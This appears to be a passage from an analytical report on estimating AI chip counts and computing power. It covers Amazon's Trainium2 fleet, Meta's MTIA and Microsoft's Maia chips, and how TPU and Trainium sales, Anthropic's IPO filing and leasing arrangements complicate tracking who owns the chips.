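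In January, You et al. cited the forecast as a sign that the total was unlikely to be far higher than Rainier's 1.3 million, but they thought the forecast was probably too low. The forecast turned out to be closer than their own estimate. SemiAnalysis estimated that Amazon made about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024. With 1.1 million for 2025, that makes about 275,000 for 2024 and 1.4 million in total. The 2025 figure and the SemiAnalysis ratio were both available before Amazon's announcement.

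| Method | Main inputs | Trainium2s by the end of 2025 | Compared with Amazon's 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus count, January 2026 | 1.3 million at two campuses, about half the fleet | 2.5 million (2–3 million) | 1.8 times |
| Campus count, revised | 1.03 million at two campuses, with ranges for both shares | 1.9 million (1.3–2.7 million) | 1.4 times |
| Packaging forecast plus growth rate | 1.1 million in 2025, four times the 2024 figure | 1.4 million | About equal |

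The packaging method has the advantage of covering the whole fleet without a guess about the share at any site. But the close match was partly luck. Morgan Stanley was forecasting most of a year ahead, and if all the Trainium3 wafers had gone to Trainium2, the same calculation would have given about 1.75 million. TSMC also packages chips before Amazon receives them, so the number packaged should be somewhat higher than the number received. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its capacity, so the method depends on what analysts can find out privately.

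### What "landed" means

Amazon's sentence settled the rough size of the fleet, ruling out 2.5 million and making most of the arguments about Rainier's share unnecessary. Amazon chose to publish the figure in a list of business highlights, without defining or dating it.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the call with investors that the number was "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI treats 1.4 million as a minimum, but reasons that Amazon would have given a higher number if it had reached 1.5 million. Because the figure appeared outside the quarterly financial results, it is probably the total as of February 5, not December 31.

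"Landed" could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. Epoch AI takes it to mean running, because Amazon described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed" in the same sentence. Epoch AI wants the number delivered by the end of 2025, to match its figures for other companies. For that purpose, Amazon's figure is too high because it counts chips up to February, and too low because it leaves out chips that were waiting for installation. Epoch AI assumes that the two effects roughly cancel out and suggests an error of about 10%.

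That margin may be too small. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, or around 3,500 a day. If "landed" means delivered, about 125,000 of the chips arrived after the new year, and the total at the end of 2025 was about 1.3 million. If it means running, and installation takes a quarter, the chips running on February 5 had arrived by early November, and adding deliveries from then through December brings the total to about 1.6 million. If installation takes two quarters, the total is about 1.9 million. These figures are rough because the daily rate assumes a total of 1.4 million, but they show that the estimate depends more on the meaning of "landed" than on rounding.

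The January estimate of 2.5 million deployed chips was too high under all of these readings. If 1.4 million chips were running in February, the estimate exceeded that number by about 1.1 million, and if some of them were not yet installed, the error was even larger.

Sources also differ on which chips the 1.4 million figure covers. TechCrunch's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab* gave it as the number of Trainium chips deployed across all three generations. Amazon's results and Jassy's remarks both apply it to Trainium2 alone, and they are the better evidence.

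### Where the other chips are

Amazon did not break down the 1.4 million by site or country. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.03 million for the two campuses leaves about 370,000 Trainium2s, or roughly 250,000 H100e, whose locations are not public. If both campuses were at the bottom of their ranges, the remainder would be about 700,000 chips.

Amazon's statements about Rainier are even less precise. In February 2026 it said Rainier had "500,000+" Trainium2s, and in April it still said nearly half a million, the number from the October launch. Amazon was probably repeating its launch figure. Taken literally, these statements would put up to 900,000 chips outside Rainier. According to Epoch AI, Amazon also often uses the name Project Rainier for New Carlisle alone, so it isn't always clear which buildings the number covers.

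### Trainium3 and the older chips

Epoch AI's total leaves out Trainium3 because Amazon had given no volumes for it. Amazon (2025) announced in December that customers could use servers with up to 144 Trainium3 chips, which together perform up to 362 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 2.5 quadrillion per chip, or 1.27 H100e, nearly twice the peak speed of a Trainium2.

If TSMC did produce 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025, they amounted to about 230,000 H100e, a quarter of the total for all Trainium2s. But probably few had reached data centers by the end of the year, since Amazon (2026) wrote in April that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". Leaving out Trainium3 therefore makes little difference to an estimate for December 2025, but makes any estimate for later in 2026 too low.

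Estimates also differ widely for the chips that came before Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates from a SemiAnalysis chart that Amazon produced about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. Inferentia is Amazon's older line of chips for running trained models. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million custom AI chips of all types that year, which would imply about a million older ones. Because an older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's peak speed, the older chips would provide about 4% of the fleet's computing power if there were 200,000 of them and about 18% if there were a million.

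### Amazon's statements since February

Amazon hasn't clearly updated the 1.4 million figure since. In April, it reported that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed. Both statements describe the share of supply that customers had reserved, so calculating a number of chips from them would require the total supply. In its second-quarter results, published in July, Amazon (2026) reported multi-gigawatt commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI and its chip business's revenue, but no number of chips.

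The figure for Anthropic hasn't changed either. In April, Anthropic expected to get more Trainium2 capacity in the first half of 2026, but in a company article later in the year, Amazon still wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran on more than one million Trainium2s. The number could have grown by hundreds of thousands in the meantime and that statement would still be true.

Power figures are becoming more common than chip counts. Under the April agreement, Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026. The fleet's power use could roughly double if that gigawatt was all new, but the fleet may have had little room to grow if the figure included the million chips Anthropic was already using. To convert the gigawatt into a number of chips, an analyst would also need the mix of the two generations and the power each chip uses,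 and Anthropic's announcement included neither.

On October 29, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. The figure clearly refers to installed chips, but not to Trainium specifically. In another account of the call (鲍 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), Jassy also speaks of AI accelerators in general, which include the Nvidia GPUs that Amazon buys in large numbers. The rate is therefore an upper limit for Trainium, about 1.7 times the pace at which Amazon was receiving Trainium2s in late 2025.

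Even an exact split would leave a wide range in computing power. A year of installations would add 1.5 million H100e if all 2.25 million chips were Trainium2s, and 2.9 million if all were Trainium3s. At its annual conference in December 2026, Amazon's cloud division introduced Trainium3SR, a version for faster inference (Dotson 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*), and presented Trainium4 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Amazon had said in February that it expected to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027, with six times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3. That figure can't be converted directly to H100e, which uses 8-bit speed.

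## Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA: chips left out of the main public count

Amazon has published one usable number for Trainium2. Meta has given only an order of magnitude for its MTIA chips, and Microsoft has published no number for Maia. Epoch AI leaves MTIA and Maia out of its totals because it believes they are too small to matter much. That was very probably right at the end of 2025, but it is less certain for 2027, when Meta and Microsoft plan to install much faster chips.

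### Meta's MTIA

Meta develops its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) chips with Broadcom, and TSMC makes them. Meta built the first two generations, MTIA 100 and 200, for ranking and recommendation, which means choosing the posts and advertisements each user sees.

Meta's March roadmap, *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), describes four more generations of the chip. MTIA 300, which trains ranking models, was already in production. Meta had finished laboratory tests of MTIA 400, its first chip meant to match leading commercial products in raw speed. MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for running generative AI models, and Meta plans to deploy both in large numbers in 2027.

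Meta aims to release a new chip about every six months. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all fit the same racks, so Meta can switch generations quickly. Outsiders who knew how many racks Meta had would still need to know which chips were in them to estimate its computing power, because an MTIA 500 has about 1.7 times the peak 8-bit speed of an MTIA 400.

In July, The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) reported on an internal Meta memo that Reuters had seen. According to the memo, a chip code-named Iris had passed six weeks of testing and would enter production in September. The newspaper calls Iris the fourth generation, which would be the MTIA 400 if the count starts at the MTIA 100. But the September production date also fits the MTIA 450, which Meta plans to deploy early in 2027.

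### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft revealed the Maia program in 2023 and detailed its first chip, Maia 100, in 2024, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces Maia 200, its 2nd-gen AI accelerator for cost-efficient inference*. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft designed Maia 100 more for image processing than for generative AI, and that the chip never ran production AI services at scale. It also reports that Marvell is a partner on Maia and that the second chip, Maia 200, was delayed by about six months, partly because of design changes OpenAI requested.

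Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, call it the company's first chip and system optimized specifically for inference. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives the chip's speed and power use. It places the first installation near Des Moines, Iowa, with a site near Phoenix, Arizona, to follow. It also gives the maximum cluster size the network supports, 6,144 chips, but not the number of chips installed.

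Microsoft announced Maia 300, the third generation of its Maia chip, on October 12, 2026 (Borkar and Dighe 2026, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*). Production deployments begin in 2027, and Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of these chips as the main inference system for its own products. Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will do or named any outside customers (Peddie 2026, *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*). Maia 200 already runs Microsoft Copilot.

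The table converts the published speeds into H100e, taking an H100 as about 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Meta's roadmap lists the MTIA 400 at five times the 8-bit speed of the MTIA 300, which implies 1.2 quadrillion operations per second for the MTIA 300. The MTIA power figures come from Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status | 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | H100e per chip | Power per chip |
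|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking models | In production by March 2026 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 800 W |
| MTIA 400 | Ranking and generative AI | Laboratory tests complete by March 2026 | 6 | 3.0 | 1,200 W |
| MTIA 500 | Generative inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 | 10 | 5.1 | 1,700 W |
| Maia 200 | Inference | Running since January 2026 | Over 5 | 2.5 | 750 W |
| Maia 300 | Inference | Production from 2027 | About 6.8 | 3.4 | 1,700 W, including its share of the rack |

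The Maia 300 speed is the least certain in the table. Peddie reports that computing power rises by up to 36% over Maia 200, and the figure here is based on the assumption that this increase applies to each chip's 8-bit speed.

### Why Epoch AI leaves them out

Epoch AI covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. It judges that all other chips together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. These include Maia, MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq.

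The judgment is based on research on individual companies, which Epoch AI describes as limited and mostly shallow; industry estimates and analysis of supplies that all advanced chips need, such as high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging; and the researchers' sense that they would be hearing more about any company that had reached the scale of AMD or Trainium. The last reason is weakest for Maia, because Microsoft mostly uses it in its own products and so has fewer outside customers who might talk about it. Analysis of supplies is a better check, since a large chip order takes up memory and packaging that other customers want.

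### An upper bound for MTIA

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference on its apps (Meta, 2026). It would probably have said so if it had a million, so one million is a reasonable ceiling.

Epoch AI thinks most of them are MTIA 100s and 200s, because the MTIA 300 had only recently launched. Meta's wording supports this, since the hundreds of thousands do inference and the MTIA 300 is for training. Epoch AI puts the computing power of the two older chips at a small fraction of an H100. Even a quarter of an H100 each, which is generous, gives:

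1,000,000 chips × 0.25 = 250,000 H100e

That is about 1.3% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts through the end of 2025. Meta had not yet deployed anything faster than the MTIA 300, so even if every chip were an MTIA 300, the total would be about 600,000 H100e, or 3%. The total is more likely 50,000 to 125,000 H100e, assuming half a million chips at a tenth to a quarter of an H100 each.

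Meta's spending of about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024 gives a rough check. Epoch AI's TPU estimates imply that Google paid about $13,500 per H100e for the v5e and $4,400 for the newer v6e. At those prices, Meta could have bought between 73,000 and 224,000 H100e. The comparison is loose because Broadcom may have charged Meta quite different prices, Meta may have spent some of the money on other products, and the figure covers only one year. It still suggests a similarly small fleet.

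The omitted chips would have needed to total about 2.2 million H100e to reach 10% of the world total at the end of 2025. If MTIA provided the full 600,000 and Intel sold 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, they would account for 850,000. The Intel figure is the top of its 2025 target, and Epoch AI doubts that Intel came close. Groq expected $500 million of revenue in 2025, which adds a little over 100,000 at $4,400 per H100e. Maia and the other omitted chips would then have had to supply more than 1.2 million H100e, equal to nearly half a million Maia 200s, which Microsoft had not yet announced. Epoch AI's judgment therefore holds comfortably for 2025.

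### Faster chips and larger plans

Sales of the chips Epoch AI does cover are also growing quickly, and exceeded 10 million H100e in 2025. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024, they will reach about 25 million in 2026 and 62 million in 2027. The omitted chips would then have to total about 5 million H100e to make up 10% of the accumulated stock at the end of 2026, and about 12 million at the end of 2027.

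Meta and Microsoft are unlikely to have installed 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, which would take about 1.7 million MTIA 400s or 2 million Maia 200s. Broadcom's revenue also suggests a much smaller number for MTIA. Its forecast for the second fiscal quarter of 2026 implies about $26 billion of custom-chip revenue a year. If Google provides the 78% that HSBC expected, that leaves $5.6 billion from all other customers. Even if all of that came from Meta, it would buy about 1.1 million H100e at the $5,200 per H100e that Google pays for a TPU v7. Broadcom's revenue is rising, but doubling this figure still gives less than half of the 5 million.

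Estimating the additions in 2027 requires converting power into chips. According to Peddie, a Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips and draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt would power about 575,000 chips in these racks, or 2 million H100e at the speed in the table. The number is lower if Microsoft's gigawatts include cooling and other power used outside the racks. For MTIA, if networking, cooling and the rest of the server add 50% to each chip's power use, a gigawatt comes to 1.7 million H100e of MTIA 400s or 2 million of MTIA 500s.

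At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, the omitted chips would need about 6 gigawatts to make up 10% of the stock at the end of 2027. To make up 10% of the computing power added during 2027, they would need only about 3.5 gigawatts installed that year, such as 2 gigawatts of Maia and 1.5 of MTIA. Neither company has publicly committed to that much in one year. Microsoft's plan starts in 2027 but could take several years. The 14 gigawatts that The News International reports for Meta include all its computing, with MTIA supplementing the Nvidia and AMD chips it buys in bulk. If a tenth of that were MTIA, it would be about 1.4 gigawatts.

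*Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026), a DIGITIMES news article, cites anonymous industry sources who expect Meta's purchases of cloud AI chips to catch up soon with Google's or Amazon's. If Meta bought custom chips at the rate Google received TPUs in late 2025, it would add about 3.9 million H100e a year, over half of what the omitted chip families would need to make up 10% of the additions in 2027. The article names Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek as partners. If it is right, analysts will find it harder to estimate Meta's chip numbers from Broadcom's accounts alone.

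OpenAI, like Meta and Microsoft, could push the omitted share over 10%. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, with the first due in the second half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. At the same conversion rate, the whole order would come to about 20 million H100e, spread over several years. The omitted share will therefore probably stay below 10% of the total stock through 2026, and may well do so through 2027, but it could easily exceed 10% of the chips added in 2027 alone.

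If sales of the other chips grew more slowly than 2.5-fold a year, the omitted families would reach 10% sooner. H100e may also understate what the new chips can do. Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack has twice as many chips, so each chip produces up to about 3.5 times as many tokens, although its computing power rises by at most 36%. Peddie attributes much of the gain to faster memory. Microsoft also claims 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems, but InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned that claim.

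### What would settle the question

A chip count from Meta or Microsoft would help most, but only if it specified the generation, because a million MTIA 200s equal at most about 250,000 H100e, while a million MTIA 500s would equal over 5 million. For MTIA, the next best evidence would be Meta's share of Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom is aiming for more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. At $5,200 per H100e, about $36 billion spent on chips outside Epoch AI's six families would be enough for them to make up 10% of the computing power added that year. Less spending would be enough if prices per unit of computing power keep falling.

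Packaging data could reveal both programs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Broadcom's share includes both MTIA and the TPU. If Marvell orders the packaging for Maia, as Broadcom does for the TPU, Maia's capacity comes out of the remaining 14%, which also covers Trainium. These shares limit how many chips each program can produce, but an analyst would need to split them further to count either chip.

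Market research firms such as TrendForce, Omdia and Counterpoint Research sell more detailed data on custom chips. Some of it appears in press releases and news reports, often as a share of the whole market. TrendForce's 27.8% forecast for 2026, for example, does not separate Maia or MTIA from the TPU. Even a count for one company can be hard to use. Epoch AI could not split Omdia's figure for Amazon by chip generation.

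Subscribers may get that breakdown, but outsiders can't check how the firms arrived at it. For Cambricon, Epoch AI uses outside analysts' estimates without confidence intervals because the analysts don't publish the models behind them. Epoch AI's own method is public, so readers could trace its Trainium2 error to particular assumptions. If Microsoft disclosed a total for Maia, readers could see whether a paid estimate had been wrong, but not why.

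## When Google and Amazon sell their chips to others

Until 2026, companies that wanted to use TPUs or Trainium chips usually had to rent time on them from Google or Amazon. Google has begun to sell TPUs outright, and Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its cloud from late 2027. These changes could make custom chips easier to count. But as of December 2026, Google had not published how many TPUs it had sold or what it earned from them.

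### Google's buyers and distributors

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said Google would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, capital markets firms and users of high-performance computing. On the July 22 earnings call, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google had first delivered TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter (Ghoshal 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). The revenue was small, and Ashkenazi expected more in 2027. She named no buyers. Google was still keeping most of its TPUs, and Pichai said it would first set aside the chips it needed for its own frontier models.

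Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian told an investor conference in September that Google makes money from TPUs in three ways, according to the Russian news report *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (ServerNews, 2026). It rents them out in its cloud, sells them for installation in customers' data centers, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

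Meta is one of the customers. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported on October 22 that Meta was serving AI models in production on TPUs. The news accompanied a Google announcement about software that lets models written in PyTorch, which Meta created, run on TPUs with little rewriting.

Two more buyers emerged within days. On October 27, Oracle announced that it would offer both eighth-generation TPUs in its cloud from 2027, which will make it the first major cloud company besides Google to do so. The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. It also reported that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, though the terms are not known. *Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh 2026), an investment newsletter, adds that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work optimizing its models for TPUs. OpenAI rented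 TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them, so the purchase is best treated as an intention until one of the companies discloses a contract.

Alphabet said in its October 28 results that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth, again without giving a number. The company also reported demand from nearly 100 customers and said it expected TPU revenue to rise substantially in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace as Alphabet Expects 2027 TPU Revenue* (2026).

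On December 1, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said in an interview that Google would sign more distribution deals like those with Oracle and Crux AI, a company backed by Blackstone. The Chinese report of the interview, 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因* (2026), dates Google's first direct deliveries to 2025, but Ashkenazi's statement to investors is stronger evidence that they began in 2026.

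### Amazon's plan for 2027

Amazon is about a year and a half behind Google. On its July 2026 earnings call, Andy Jassy said that revenue from Amazon's custom chips had passed an annual rate of $25 billion, and for the first time suggested that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centers it doesn't operate (Chen 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). On October 29 he told investors that customers kept asking for Trainium outside Amazon's cloud, and said of selling it there, "we intend to do so late in 2027". Amazon's announcement included no prices, customers or specifications (EconoTimes 2026, *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027*). *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen 2026) links the decision to manufacturing capacity at TSMC. When that capacity is short, selling a Trainium leaves Amazon with one fewer to rent out.

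The $25 billion came from renting chips, not selling them, since Amazon wasn't yet selling Trainium outside its cloud. It covers Graviton processors as well as Trainium. A rented chip earns revenue every year, so dividing the total by a chip's purchase price doesn't give a chip count. Dividing by the roughly $4,000 that a Trainium2 costs Amazon, for example, gives 6.25 million chips, more than four times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February.

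A company also records revenue from a chip at different times depending on whether it sells the chip or rents it out. EconoTimes reports that a direct sale may bring in revenue earlier, while renting can bring in more over five to six years. If Amazon starts selling Trainium in late 2027 and reports only one figure for custom chips, that figure will mix one-time sales with yearly rent, making it harder than it is now to estimate the number of chips.

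### What each arrangement records

Custom chips now reach their users in four ways, which leave different records.

| Arrangement | Example | Owner of the chip | Records it creates | What outsiders still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for the company's own models | TPUs running Google's own models | Google | Google's payments to Broadcom or MediaTek, inside those companies' revenue | Number, generation and site |
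| Rented from the designer's cloud | Trainium2s that Anthropic uses | Amazon | Cloud revenue, and sometimes the customer's spending commitments | Number, and often the type of chip |
| Sold for a customer's building | TPUs at Meta | The customer or a leasing company | The seller's revenue, and the buyer's assets, leases or debts | Number and price, and often the buyer's name |
| Sold through another cloud | TPUs at Oracle from 2027 | Oracle | Google's sale to Oracle, then Oracle's cloud revenue | Who uses the chips |

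Selling a chip, unlike keeping it or renting it out, creates a record of revenue tied to a chip that changes hands. If the buyer is abroad, the sale may also require an export licence that names the buyer. But Google includes TPU sales in Google Cloud's revenue, along with rent from Nvidia GPUs and all other cloud income.

That total still gives a rough ceiling on TPU sales in the third quarter. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $5.9 billion, from $24.8 billion in the second quarter to $30.7 billion in the third. TPU sales were small in the second quarter, so unless the rest of the cloud business shrank, they were probably not much above $5.9 billion in the third. The bank Morgan Stanley forecast in August that Google would sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $5.9 billion of sales would be 0.23 gigawatts. If a gigawatt of TPUs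 provides about 2 million H100e, as a gigawatt of Microsoft's Maia 300 would, the ceiling is about 450,000 H100e.

Google received more than twice that in the last quarter of 2025 (976,000 H100e of TPUs), and TPU shipments have grown a lot since. Outside sales therefore took at most perhaps 25% of new TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The share was probably much lower, because Google Cloud was growing quickly before it sold any chips.

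### Anthropic's filing

Buyers' records can be more informative than Google's. Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing its shares, on October 26, 2026, and amended it twice in November. Parekh finds roughly $400 billion of commitments tied to TPUs in the original filing, made up of three parts:

- $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
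- $114.5 billion committed to Google Cloud, without a breakdown between TPUs and other services
- $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPU computing with Google and other providers from 2028 to 2031

Only the first part is both signed and clearly for TPUs. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's first amendment listed a minimum of $121.3 billion for Google and left the estimate for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations. The same amendment listed $895.4 billion in total signed compute and infrastructure commitments. If the Broadcom leases did not change, they make up 18% of that total, or 32% together with the Google minimum. Parekh's estimate that about half of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs depends on later spending that Anthropic has only estimated.

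Converting the Broadcom leases into computing power is difficult. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes an April filing in which Broadcom said Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through it from 2027. If the $161.2 billion pays for those 3.5 gigawatts alone, it comes to $46 billion per gigawatt over five years. At Morgan Stanley's implied sale price of $26 billion per gigawatt, the same money would buy 6.1 gigawatts. A lease costs more than a purchase because the customer also pays for financing and the lessor's profit, so using a sale price for leased chips could lead to an error this large. At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would be about 7 million H100e, nearly twice the TPU computing power Google had received by the end of 2025.

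Anthropic's filing doesn't show how many chips that is. The contracts are among its 33 exhibits, but Anthropic blacked out the price per chip pod (a group of linked chips) and the capacity units in its agreement with Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). SEC rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors. A regulator with the power to demand the full contracts could see the omitted numbers.

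Anthropic's IPO filing gives a rough breakdown of how the company uses its computing, which a list of chip owners would not. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and it estimates that less than a third went to serving customers and most went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

### Who owns the chips that Anthropic leases

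Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Other companies will carry the chips on their balance sheets.

One group of TPUs belongs to a company set up to own them. Epoch AI reports that about $35 billion of debt is paying for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic to lease, and that Anthropic is leasing five data centers from the infrastructure company Fluidstack for its computing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, finds that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the chip debt and that the details are spread across four other companies' filings.

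Broadcom also appears in the exhibits as the lessor. An Anthropic subsidiary owes it quarterly rent on equipment, and Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that rent as notes (promises to pay later) at 9% interest. KSL carries the Reuters story on this arrangement, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loan is useful to an outside analyst mainly because it confirms that Broadcom leases chips out as well as selling them.

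Companies that have contracts with Anthropic rarely name it in their filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the November 10 version of Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. In only four of 18 relationships did each side name the other. Broadcom named Anthropic in its April filing but called it "our customer" in its quarterly report, and Alphabet called it "a private company".

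Whether a supplier names a customer depends largely on the size of the deal relative to the supplier's revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet did not name Anthropic. The data network company Akamai named Anthropic because their contract, worth about $1.7 billion a year, came to 39% of Akamai's revenue. If Alphabet can leave a customer of Anthropic's size unnamed, it is unlikely to name most of its nearly 100 potential TPU customers.

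OpenAI would be even harder to track because it has no public filing of its own, as AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) points out. If it bought TPUs, outsiders would have to rely on what its suppliers and lenders disclose.

Landlords' filings help show where Anthropic's computing capacity is, which its contracts with chip suppliers mostly don't specify. Anthropic (2026) said in April only that the vast majority of its new TPU capacity would be in the United States. Cape Fear Advisors, tracing Anthropic's capacity, found that the data center company TeraWulf had disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Such a lease establishes the site and power limit, but identifying the type of chip requires another source because Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

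### Counting the same chip twice

Once chips pass through several companies, each company can book revenue for the same one. Suppose Google buys a TPU v7 from Broadcom for $12,000, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, and sells it to a customer. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a 30% gross margin on its TPU sales, so the price would be about $17,100:

$12,000 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ $17,100

Broadcom and Google would together report about $29,100 for one chip. An analyst who added up their TPU revenue and divided by $12,000 would count 2.4 chips. In practice Google sells complete systems that include networking and other equipment, so the overcount could be larger.

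Oracle will earn rent on the TPUs that Google sold it, and the company that rents them may list the payments among its own commitments. AIStockWire's tracker of signed AI computing contracts includes about $300 billion that OpenAI has committed to Oracle. If any of that money pays for TPUs, adding the contract to Google's chip sales would count those TPUs twice. The tracker is a reasonable measure of what buyers have promised to spend, but it can't be combined with suppliers' revenue to estimate the number of chips.

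When Broadcom supplies a customer directly and Google isn't the buyer, the chips appear in Broadcom's revenue but not in Google's spending. Assigning every TPU to Google, as Epoch AI's ownership estimates did for 2025, would then overstate what Google owns, while counting only Google's purchases would miss these chips. With 3.5 gigawatts involved, either error could exceed all the TPU computing power Google held at the end of 2025.

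The sources disagree on who sells Anthropic its TPUs. ServerNews gives Anthropic as an example of Google selling directly to a customer, but according to Broadcom's April filing, Anthropic gets its capacity through Broadcom. The forecasts for 2027 may therefore overlap. Morgan Stanley's 3.2 gigawatts of Google sales and Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic add up to 6.7 gigawatts, but much of that is the same hardware if Morgan Stanley counted the Anthropic chips. Broadcom also gives only a starting year, so some of its 3.5 gigawatts may arrive after 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, the 3.5 gigawatts are separate from the one gigawatt Anthropic was to get in 2026 under its agreement with Google Cloud.

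Leasing can also make revenue-based estimates count chips in the wrong year. Under US accounting rules, a lessor books revenue at the start if the lease amounts to a sale, and over the lease term otherwise. If Broadcom spreads the revenue from a five-year lease evenly, only about a fifth of a chip's total rent appears in each year, and dividing that by a sale price would miss most of the chips delivered.

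Analysts can avoid most of these errors by counting each chip once, when Broadcom or MediaTek delivers it, and using later sales and leases only to work out who has it. Working out who has each chip was unnecessary while Google owned nearly every TPU. It now requires information that Google, Broadcom and their customers only partly publish.

### Whether outside sales make custom chips easier to track

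The sales trend gives some support to the view that TPUs and Trainiums are joining the merchant market and that ordinary sales tracking will soon cover them. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 3.2 gigawatts for 2027 is more than ten times the 0.3 gigawatts it expected Google to sell in the second half of 2026. At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, 3.2 gigawatts is 6.4 million H100e. Analysts expected Google's program to produce over 4 million TPUs in 2026, or about 9 million H100e if most were v7s. Outside sales would take a little over a quarter of 2027 production if it grows 2.5-fold, in line with the recent growth of the whole market, and about two thirds if it doesn't grow. Either share would be large enough for Alphabet's investors to want a separate figure.

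The evidence from 2026 better fits the opposing view, that sales reveal only the chips that are sold. Google kept most of its TPUs, disclosed neither the number nor the revenue of those it sold, and named few buyers. Anthropic's filing is much more detailed, but Anthropic published it because it wanted to list its shares. Meta files with the SEC, but it buys so much hardware that a purchase of TPUs could easily go unnoticed in its total spending.

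Sales have also made it harder to determine who owns the chips. Some TPUs now belong to customers, leasing companies or other clouds, and buyers can resell or move the chips Google has sold without paying Google again.

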